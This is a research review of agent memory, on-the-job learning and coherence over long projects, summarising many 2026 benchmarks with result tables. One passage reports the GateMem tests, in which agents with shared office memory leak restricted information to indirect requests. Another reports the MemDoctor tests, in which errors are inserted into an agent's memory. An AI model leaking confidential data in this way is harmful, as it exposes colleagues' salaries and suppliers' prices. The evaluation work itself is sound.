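Li and colleagues tested whether memory systems use stored facts when a request depends on them but doesn't ask for them. They hid 125 personal facts in a long series of unrelated conversations, then tested each fact with a direct question and an indirect request. The six memory systems recalled up to 100% of the facts when asked directly, but none used the relevant fact in more than 14.4% of the indirect requests. GPT-5 mini, the model the systems ran on, handled 84% of these requests when the fact was in its context window.

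Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the wording of the request resembled the stored fact, which is when a search works, so the 14.4% is not a success rate for ordinary work. The experiment does show that asking an agent what it remembers is a poor test of whether it will use the information. A manager who asked the agent about quotes would get the right rule but might still receive a renewal with only one quote.

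Keeping a profile of important facts permanently in the context window raised the score to 68.8%. But the window has limited space, so someone or something has to decide which facts to include. Giving the agent a search tool may not be enough, since the coding agents in *Delivery, Not Storage* almost never consulted their memory voluntarily. For the supplier work, the harness could show the current purchasing rules whenever the agent opens a renewal. The agent then wouldn't have to notice that it needs them, but this works only for situations that somebody foresaw.

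A model may fail to use a fact even when it is in the context window. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests cases in which a user mentions something early on, such as a cello in the trunk of the car, and much later says only that they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello. According to Ding and colleagues' summary of the results, models become much worse at this as the context grows.

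### DolphinBench: memory in office tasks

Most requests at work hint only weakly that something from the past matters. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) built *DolphinBench* around such requests. All three work for Mem0, whose memory system is one of those they compare. The benchmark has three fictional users: a startup CEO, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager. Each has several years of history in 3,400 to 5,128 messages, or about 500,000 tokens. The agent works through all the messages, then carries out 200 tasks per user in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Notion and GitHub.

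In one task, Morgan, the CEO, is out early and asks for a small latte for pickup without naming a café. In a January conversation, Morgan had mentioned "still doing blue bottle if i'm out early enough", so the agent has to order from Blue Bottle. A program checks that the order went through and a language model checks that it went to the right café, so the agent gets no credit for only answering in text.

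Rathi and colleagues also verified that every task needs memory. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna attempt each task twice with the relevant old messages and twice without them. They kept a task only if both attempts with the messages passed every check and both attempts without them failed. This removes tasks with faulty answer keys and tasks an agent could complete from the request alone.

The costs in the table cover reading the histories and carrying out the 600 tasks. Hermes and Claude Code are harnesses. The last row comes from a later evaluation by a different group.

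| Harness and model | Memory system | Tasks completed | Total cost | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Built-in | 65.67% | $61.48 | 44.35 s |
| Hermes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Mem0 | 70.67% | $96.21 | 37.69 s |
| Hermes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Hindsight | 69.50% | $84.65 | 55.31 s |
| Hermes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Honcho | 68.50% | $142.85 | 44.66 s |
| Hermes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Supermemory | 59.17% | $345.64 | 52.68 s |
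| Hermes, MiniMax M3 | Built-in | 26.50% | $107.03 | 51.40 s |
| Hermes, MiniMax M3 | Mem0 | 47.83% | $148.02 | 46.95 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | Built-in | 26.33% | $1,132.75 | 32.19 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | Honcho | 35.83% | $1,565.82 | 37.92 s |
| Hermes, GPT-6 Luna | Memanto | 83.83% | $10.86 | 15.32 s |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the best external memory system scored only five points higher than the one built into the harness, while Mem0 added 21 points with MiniMax M3. The choice of model and harness mattered more than the choice among the better memory systems.

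The certification makes comparisons between models a little unfair. GPT-5.6 Luna had passed every task when given the right messages, so its failures in the main test were probably mostly due to memory. Nobody ran this check on MiniMax M3 or Claude Sonnet 5, so they may have failed some tasks for other reasons.

In November, *Evaluating Memanto on DolphinBench for AI Agents* (Khan, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026) reported the much higher score in the last row. Four of the five authors are affiliated with EdgeAI Innovations, which develops Memanto. The team used the benchmark's own grading, but a newer model, less reasoning effort and a limit of 6 steps per conversation instead of the 60 allowed in earlier runs. They copied the other systems' scores from Rathi and colleagues without rerunning those systems. They also told the agent to save the information in every message, including dates, amounts,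 names and corrections, so it had less to decide about what to save. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the 13-point gain cannot be credited to Memanto alone. The result does show that a complete system of late 2026 can do about five in six of these tasks at low cost.

An error rate of one in six is still high for a job. If each of the analyst's sixty renewals depended on one remembered detail, about ten would go wrong. The benchmark is also easier than a job. Each task requires only one to four graded actions, and the agent finishes reading the history before the first task, so it never has to take in news while it works.

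### When stored facts go out of date

An agent may rely on a remembered fact that is no longer true. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 161 tasks in which a simulated customer returns to the same agent over several sessions to make reservations or place orders. To succeed, the agent must leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory answer and make the necessary tool calls in the right order.

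The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, completed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48% all three times. Most failures were missing tool calls, and agents most often skipped lookups, such as checking a customer's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues infer from the missing calls that the agents treated the history as a description of the present. They tested mostly small open models, and their scoring fails an agent that skips a check even if the old information is still correct.

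Employees judge all the time which remembered facts may be out of date. An analyst can rely on remembering the packaging supplier's name from last month, but should check the price again before signing. An agent's memory entries would have to indicate how quickly they go out of date, and the agent would have to act on that information.

When a new fact arrives, the software can overwrite the old one or keep it and mark it as replaced. Overwriting is tidier, but it destroys earlier versions that the analyst sometimes needs. Either way, as *StaleBench* (2026) points out, the software first has to recognize that two statements are about the same thing. This can be difficult when one is a casual remark in a chat and the other is a clause in a policy document.

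*StaleBench* also shows how much harm outdated versions can do. Two methods of matching statements returned the same top result for all 468 queries and differed only in the other entries they passed to the model. When the entries had no visible dates, the model's accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between the two methods. Ranking the current rule first is therefore not enough if outdated versions are passed along with it unlabelled.

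Even when agents know that something has changed, they can still plan around the old value, according to *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026). Checking a draft for outdated statements often misses this, because the draft may never mention the fact it depends on. For example, an agent might schedule three days for the packaging renewal, which is only enough if one quote will do, without mentioning quotes anywhere in the schedule.

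Hidden copies also make deletion difficult. Ding and colleagues found that many systems "forget" by ranking old entries lower, so the right search can still find them. Others delete the entry but not the summaries made from it. If the agent has already acted on a bad entry, someone must also find and undo those actions. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any way to reverse such consequences.

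### Memory shared by a team

A company would gain little from the finance director's rule if only one agent knew it. But if colleagues and their agents share memory, the company has to decide who may see each entry and who may correct it. In the *AIM* (2026) framework, each entry has rules about who can read it, and only the user who created it can change or delete it. This stops one person's agent from overwriting another's notes, but it also means a colleague who spots a wrong deadline in the analyst's notes cannot fix it. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) instead lets designated stewards edit a team's shared workspace, while viewers can only read and build on it.

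Permissions do not help if the agent discloses what it has read. *GateMem* (2026) tests agents that use one shared memory to serve many people, including in simulated offices with about 18 participants each. It measures how often an agent answers legitimate requests (U), fails to protect restricted information (A), and fails to treat deleted information as gone (F). The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), so leaks lower an agent's score even if it answers every legitimate request.

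With the whole office history in its context, GPT-5.4 answered 89.6% of legitimate requests but failed 33.9% of the tests on restricted information and 4.5% of those on deleted information, for a score of 56.5%. A search that took account of who was asking cut the access failures to 19.9%, but useful answers also fell to 76.0%, so the score barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the full history had the highest score in the office setting, 67.9%. Some of the requests deliberately seek information indirectly, so well-meaning colleagues would probably cause fewer leaks. But a failure rate of about one in five is too high for a memory that includes salaries or a supplier's confidential prices.

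Sharing also spreads mistakes. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into an agent's memory and followed them to the final answer. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 80% of them were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The agent quoted the wrong entry in 97% of its wrong answers, so the answers looked well supported. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. This is another reason not to store only extracted facts or summaries.

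Correct memories can cause errors too. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems on the histories of real software projects, identified 115 failed attempts in which a remembered solution misled the agent. Agents applied an old fix to the wrong component, or kept following it after evidence from the current task contradicted it.

A mistake becomes harder to remove once an agent writes new memories based on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes writing new memories from a bad entry from using the same entry again. Suppose the analyst's agent wrongly records that the maintenance contract's notice deadline is months away. A colleague's agent reads this, leaves maintenance out of the quarterly plan, and then saves a note that no maintenance decisions are due this quarter. Correcting the original entry will not correct the note. *MAP-Graph* (2026) proposes that each entry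 reference the entries it came from, so that software can find everything that depends on a withdrawn entry. Here, the software would find the note, but someone would still have to discover that the deadline was wrong.

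## Learning on the job from experience and feedback

Suppose the manager returns the analyst's first renewal summary because it omits last year's price. An agent with a good memory saves this correction and includes last year's price from then on. The manager returns the second summary because it omits the notice period, and the third because it omits a higher delivery charge. The agent saves these corrections too and never repeats a mistake, but the manager still returns the tenth summary with a new complaint. A person would probably have worked out by the fourth summary that the manager wants everything that bears on whether the deal is good.

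Learning on the job, also called continual learning, means getting better at later tasks because of experience and feedback from earlier ones. An agent can remember every correction and still hardly improve. The later tasks have to be different, since using feedback to fix the same summary is only revision. The experience also has to cause the improvement. An agent that reviews contracts might do better in its third week because the contracts are simpler, or because its developer has released a better model. To rule out these explanations, a tester has to compare the agent with an identical one that lacks the experience.

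### What can change in an agent

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe learning as an update to two things:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and s for everything the harness stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. The experience, e, consists of records of what the agent did and what happened, along with any corrections or rewards. U is the procedure that computes new weights and a new stored state from the old ones and the experience, and n counts the updates.

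Suppose a manager returns an agent's summary for the third time, and the agent's notes already contain corrections from the first two. The agent's method of learning from feedback determines whether it adds the new complaint as a third isolated note or replaces all three with a rule about what the manager needs to know. Most agents have fixed weights, so all their learning has to happen in what they store outside the weights, such as these notes.

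The formula also gives a way to sort the methods for making agents learn.

| Method | What changes | Applied to the renewal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Train the model on past summaries as the manager corrected them |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Reward the model for summaries the manager accepts |
| Test-time training | Weights, or a small adaptive memory inside the system | Adjust the model on the contracts it is reading during the work |
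| Lessons | Stored state | Write down why a summary came back and what to do next time |
| Reusable skills | Stored state | Save a procedure or script that extracts prices, charges and notice periods |
| Past cases | Stored state | Find the accepted summary of a similar contract and adapt it |

Changing a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new severely damages the model's earlier abilities. This happens because a model uses the same weights for many abilities, so an adjustment that helps with one can overwrite another. A model trained for months on renewal summaries might get worse at interpreting the contracts they summarize. Researchers demonstrated the problem in small neural networks in 1989. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, by protecting the weights that earlier tasks depend on, or by freezing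 the original model and training a small set of additional weights.

These remedies have drawbacks. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey and proposed framework, separate sets of additional weights can conflict when developers merge them, and a system may apply the wrong set to a task. A single experience is also hard to remove once training has spread it across the weights. If the finance director drops the rule about competing quotes, deleting a note about the rule is easier than finding the part of a model that contains it.

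Stored state is easier to inspect and undo than changes to the weights, but an agent can still lose access to it. The survey uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where an entry still exists but now ranks too low in the search to be returned. Knowledge in the weights needs no search, and it may carry over to situations unlike the one in which the agent learned it. Weights are therefore attractive for skills that an agent uses constantly and that somebody has checked.

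### Continual Learning Exam

Zhao and colleagues published the largest recent test of this kind in October 2026. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each with five assignments from the same job. The ladders cover 89 roles in 12 fields, including finance, healthcare, engineering and law. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments draw on facts, files, preferences or methods from earlier ones.

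One ladder concerns a team whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent first compares this version with the latest one and lists the fixes that affect the chip. On the second level, it uses the list to investigate whether a counter on the chip gives reliable readings. On the third, it adapts the fixes to the old core and reruns its earlier tests. On the fourth, it does a security review of the patched core. On the last, it writes a notice of known faults for customers who have already bought chips, some of which use an even older core.

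The agents work with 23,981 real input files and 19 simulated applications, which keep their data from one level to the next. Another agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, grades each submission against a checklist. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item, and the average checklist grows from 18.7 items on the first level to 36.8 on the last.

Zhao and colleagues tested 17 configurations of 11 models and four harnesses. The model weights stayed fixed, but each harness could keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next. Every configuration went through the whole benchmark twice. In the first run, it had one submission per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In the second, it received a hint after a failed submission and could revise once. The hint gave the broad category of the failure but not the checklist items or the answer.

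| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and revision | First level passed, with feedback | All five levels passed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 85.8% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 74.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 65.0% | 17.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8% | 33.2% | 68.3% | 12.5% |
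| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.3% | 25.3% | 56.7% | 8.3% |
| Hermes, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 62.5% | 15.8% |
| Hermes, Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 20.3% | 30.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | 74.2% | 2.5% |
| Hermes, Hy3 | 20.3% | 27.3% | 60.8% | 10.0% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 13.3% |
| Hermes, GLM 5.3 | 22.5% | 24.0% | 62.5% | 5.0% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 59.2% | 5.8% |
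| OpenClaw, Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 14.5% | 21.2% | 48.3% | 6.7% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen3.8-Max | 18.2% | 19.8% | 65.0% | 1.7% |
| OpenClaw, Hy3 | 9.8% | 14.0% | 37.5% | 5.8% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
| OpenClaw, GLM 5.3 | 6.2% | 11.5% | 27.5% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of levels and completing 28 of the 120 ladders. Feedback and revision raised the scores of 16 of the 17 configurations, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and went from 8 completed ladders to 23. Doing well on the first level did not guarantee much further progress. In Hermes, Qwen3.8-Max passed the first level of 74.2% of the ladders but completed only 2.5%.

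The harness made a large difference. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes and 16.8% in OpenClaw, though they used nearly twice as many tokens in Hermes. Newer models were not always better. In an additional comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels with feedback, three percentage points lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash in the same harness.

### Failure to learn or hard tasks?

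The headline score understates how well the best agent did on the levels it attempted, because levels it never reached count as failures. With feedback, Claude Opus 5 reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of those 378, or 76%.

It also didn't clearly do worse at higher levels. It passed 86% of the first levels it attempted, then 66% of the second, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. Across all the configurations, the median pass rate with feedback rose from 55% on the second level to 80% on the fifth, even though the checklists got longer. This rise might reflect learning, but it might also reflect selection, because an agent reaches the fifth level only on ladders where it has already passed four levels, and these are probably the ladders that suit it best.

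Grading errors also make the results harder to interpret. In a sample, the grader agreed with human reviewers on 96.9% of individual checklist items. If the disagreements were spread evenly, more than half of the submissions with a typical 27-item checklist would contain at least one, and one wrongly failed item is enough to end a ladder. Errors probably cluster in fewer submissions, but Zhao and colleagues report agreement only for single items.

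The median gain of 5.3 points reflects the combined effects of a hint and another attempt at the same assignment, so it doesn't measure learning on the job either. Some agents would have improved on a second attempt without the hint. Passing more levels also gave agents access to assignments they had not reached in the first run.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a further experiment could isolate the value of what an agent retains from one ladder to the next. A tester would reset the harness before each ladder and keep the model, tasks, feedback and budgets the same. If the scores hardly changed, the retained knowledge had contributed little. Testing for learning within a ladder is harder, because 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels, and an agent without those files would fail for lack of materials. But the benchmark lets an agent start partway up with prepared files,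 so a tester could give the same files to an agent starting on the fourth level and to one that had worked its way there, and compare the two.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without experience on a different set of tasks. It covers six areas, from sales forecasting to poker, and each contains a pattern that an agent can discover only by working in that area. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent gets a higher reward for using fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the table names change, and part of that knowledge becomes wrong.

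Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. They calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best result in the paper was an average gain of 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved when its whole history stayed in the context window. All twelve systems the paper compared had a positive average gain, so these agents of early 2026 did learn something, but even the best missed about three quarters of the possible improvement.

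Most of the learning took place in a few areas. The best system improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping radio signals, but barely at poker or working in an unfamiliar codebase. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it after feedback contradicted it. An analyst would make the same mistake by deciding in the first week that the manager only cares about price, and still believing it after the manager's feedback showed otherwise.

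Special memory systems did not help much. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.1% with the full history in context and 20.2% with Mem0, but only 7.8% when the model kept its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% at more than three times the cost of the full history. The notes seem to have left out things the model could have used. But the sequences contain only tens of problems, and a history of many months would not fit in the context window. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights.

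### MetaClaw-Bench: adding weight updates

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested both kinds of change. The system starts with lessons. When the agent fails, a language model examines the record and writes a short instruction, such as always backing up a file before modifying it. The harness adds relevant instructions to the prompt in later tasks.

The system also uses reinforcement learning to train a small set of additional weights while the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting on their calendar. It uses only attempts made since the latest instructions took effect, because training on earlier attempts would penalize the model for mistakes that an instruction has already fixed.

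The accompanying benchmark, MetaClaw-Bench, has 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Some are multiple-choice questions about procedures, and others require the agent to create or edit a file that a program checks. The first part lasts 30 days and gets harder over time, and each question comes with feedback on the previous one. The second part lasts 14 days and depends more on house rules such as date formats and file names. In the table, "files correct" is the share of file tasks that passed every check.

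| Model and condition | Part I accuracy | Part I files correct | Part II accuracy | Part II files correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no adaptation | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, no adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, instructions | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, instructions and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

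Because the same models also ran without adaptation, these results are better evidence of learning than the scores in *Continual Learning Exam*. Some cases fit the definition well. For example, GPT-5.2 learned the backup rule on the second day and applied it to a project board on the nineteenth. When it ran without the rule, it overwrote the board and failed the check.

The instructions had less effect on whether Kimi K2.5 could do a complicated task. On day 18, it had to add a record with four fields to a deployment log. An instruction told it how to write the time, but it still left out the list of changes. After the weight updates, it filled in all four fields. In the second part, its share of correct files rose from about 9% in the first four days to 100% on days 12 and 14, though each day had only about 11 file tasks.

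It is less clear what the weight updates taught. They brought Kimi K2.5 roughly to GPT-5.2's starting level in Part I, and not quite that far in Part II. They may therefore have made a weaker model generally more reliable at handling files, which a better model could already do, rather than teaching it much about this workplace. Updating GPT-5.2's weights might have helped settle this, but Xia and colleagues did not do so. They also did not test the updates without the instructions. Kimi's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell slightly after training, possibly because improving one ability weakened another.

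Xia and colleagues caution that they wrote the tasks themselves and that the size of the gains may not carry over to real work. The benchmark also favors rules that a program can check, such as a date format, which is much easier to learn from feedback than how much detail a finance director wants.

### Deployed systems that learn from their users

Some companies already retrain models on what users do with them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer, uses people's interactions with the agent as a training signal and produces a new version of the model every five hours. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because simulated users don't behave exactly like people.

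In Cursor's test of this method on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, according to a summary in Daily Dose of Data Science. These improvements are small, but they were measured while people did their own work. Both measures are imperfect signs of quality, since an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed its flaws.

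Cursor uses a similar method for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions with a keystroke. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

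This is learning from use, but an employee also learns what a particular employer wants. Cursor trains its model on feedback from its users in general, which improves it for the typical programmer. The manager's wish to see last year's price would barely affect such a model, and it should not have much effect, because other managers may want something else. Training a separate model for each employer would avoid this problem, but the renewals analyst produces only a few summaries a week, far less data than Tab gets from hundreds of millions of daily requests.

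### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, starts from this shortage of data and argues that agents can get most of the practical benefits of learning on the job without changing their weights. This contradicts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who considers continual learning necessary for AI to transform the economy.

Under the proposal, the agent writes short notes after each task, such as that the company prefers German, and these always stay in its context window. It also writes detailed documentation, which it keeps on disk and consults when necessary. Coding agents already do a version of this. The essay attributes the poor results so far to the difficulty of writing such notes, because a model has to judge what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and then say it in very few words.

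The essay estimates how long an agent's notes would fit in its context window, assuming the window holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of it. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each one would fill the other half in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. By then there would probably be a new model, which could take over the notes and compress them. It would also be more intelligent, so the weights would still improve, but through the developer's ordinary releases.

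Developers could also train models to write better notes. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would use them on further tasks. The reward would depend on how well both copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Most of the further tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. This proposal from the essay is an untested sketch.

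One of several objections in the comments compared an agent's notes with a person's. Someone who depends on notes can work precisely with more material than they could remember, but an expert has absorbed the subject and doesn't need to look things up. The essay's reply is that an AI reads thousands of times faster than a person, so consulting notes is closer to remembering. The commenter answered that models have trouble paying attention to everything in front of them and are often worse at it than people.

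Another reader argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window, but can't become one of the world's best players by reading roughly as many games as a human champion has studied. This reader doubted that more training of the current kind would change that, and thought some job skills were similar because nobody can write them down in a useful form. The essay's defender replied that a model playing an invented game could write notes on its mistakes and that the next copy would play better. Both may be right, since notes could improve a model's play without ever bringing it close to expert level.

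Confidentiality is a reason to prefer notes over training. Many businesses will not let a developer train a shared model on their internal records, but they can keep notes on their own systems. Training a private copy avoids sharing the data with other customers, but the employer would have to repeat the training whenever it adopted a new model. As a compromise, one commenter proposed that companies fine-tune models in stages, for example first for legal work, then for one country's law and then for a particular firm, and leave the remaining details to notes and search.

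The experiments support parts of both positions. Asawa and colleagues and the GPT-5.2 results in MetaClaw-Bench show that agents can improve without changes to their weights. But the notes that models currently write are often poor. In *Continual Learning Bench*, they lost much of the value of the full history, and in Trainee-Bench, they did not help GPT-4o on its second day. Better models may well write better notes, as the essay predicts. Kimi K2.5's failure to fill in a four-field record is harder to fix with notes, because the model needed to carry out the task more reliably.

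Good notes would probably be enough for most of the renewals work. The analyst needs to know who approves what, which suppliers matter and what belongs in a summary, and this fits on a few pages. Notes may not be enough for negotiation, because an experienced buyer can often tell from a supplier's wording whether a price is final but might not be able to explain how.

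## Keeping a multi-week project coherent

Coherence means keeping goals, decisions and work products consistent over a long project. The analyst's goal in the supplier renewals is to avoid overpaying, but an agent might gradually replace that goal with renewing every contract on time. It might decide in the first week to negotiate two packaging contracts together for a discount, then renew one of them alone in the third week. The tracking sheet might show the old freight price while the approval request shows the new one. An agent with a perfect memory could make all these mistakes, because remembering a decision doesn't ensure that later work follows it.

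A project can stay coherent even when its plan changes. When the finance director announces the rule about competing quotes, the analyst should change the schedule, warn the suppliers about the delay and update the tracking sheet. The project becomes incoherent if the analyst does only one of these things.

An agent can run for a long time without being coherent. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app in the style of Slack. The app is better evidence of coherence than the 30 hours, since its parts have to work together, but Claude had Slack as a model to follow.

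Finishing one long, well-specified task requires some coherence, but the specification helps by defining the result. The renewals analyst has dozens of tasks that compete for the same time and approvals, and facts change during the work.

### Converting tokens into working time

Aschenbrenner estimated how much human work a model could do if it could think coherently for longer. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week.

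| Tokens of coherent thinking | Human working time |
|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes (models in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek |
| Millions | Several months |

Aschenbrenner did not think producing more tokens would be enough. He observed that the models of 2024 could read long texts, but strayed from the task or got stuck when they had to write a lot themselves. He thought this made sense because the internet contains very few complete records of a person's thinking during a month-long project, so models had little to learn from.

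The table covers only thinking, but the analyst spends much of the three weeks reading contracts, waiting for quotes and finding out what has changed. The table also counts every token as equally useful, although an agent could write a million tokens about the renewals and still contradict a promise it made to a supplier on the first day.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a project takes n steps, and at each step the agent has the same small chance p of making a mistake that ruins the project. If the mistakes are independent, so that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of success is:

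P = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 1,000-step project succeeds about 37% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of these mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired one falls to 0.01% per step, and the project succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Steps | No mistakes repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
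| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten therefore lets a project run ten times as long with the same chance of success. Long office projects need this because they take so many steps. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) puts a workload of about 45 office tasks at 500 to more than 1,500 steps. An agent with that workload every working day would take 7,500 to more than 22,500 steps in three weeks.

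In practice, mistakes are not independent. If the analyst misreads the maintenance contract's amendment in the first week, the notice date, negotiating schedule and quarterly plan will probably all be wrong. Failures to repair mistakes can also be related, because an agent that misread a clause may well misread it again when it checks its work. It might catch nearly all its typing errors but miss almost all its misreadings.

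Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic. If nine projects in ten carry no risk of a fatal mistake and the tenth has a 1% risk at every step, the average risk per step is still 0.1%. But 90% of projects with 1,000 steps would then succeed, instead of the 37% the formula predicts. The formula shows why catching mistakes matters, but it can't predict how a particular project will turn out.

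### METR's time horizon

METR directly measures how well agents handle long tasks. It times people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, then has agents attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, relating task length to the agent's chance of completing the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%. Length is measured in human working time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

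Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) lists time horizons of about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest ones.

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones METR included and on the shape of the curve. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

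The choice of curve also makes it hard to test the error formula against METR's data. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's paper, reports about a fifth. The ratio may be lower because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, but either of the two largest adjustments METR describes would raise it to about a third or more.

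METR extended its measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a workweek, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had extrapolated that agents would handle one-month tasks, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at the new rate agents would get there around the middle of 2027.

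A one-month horizon would still not mean that agents could do a month of an employee's job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones, and four of them matter for the renewals:

- A program can score every task, so there is less need for judgment. No program can decide whether a negotiated price is good.
- The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, whereas suppliers bargain.
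- Few tasks involve a scarce resource. The analyst has time to negotiate only one of two contracts properly.
- Few tasks punish a mistake severely. Missing a notice deadline could commit the company to another full term.

Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected, that goals can change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. The length of METR's tasks does not capture these features. For example, a person might need a week for a programming problem that never changes, while the renewals change almost daily.

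Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. This is too strong, since an agent that can only do ten-minute tasks could hardly do the job, and agents have made rapid progress on longer ones. But the early version of METR's paper found that agents performed much worse on messier, less structured tasks, so Witkin is right that the horizons don't carry over directly to ordinary work. The horizons also vary between fields. A January note by METR (2026) gave horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, although agents have become much better at computer use since then.

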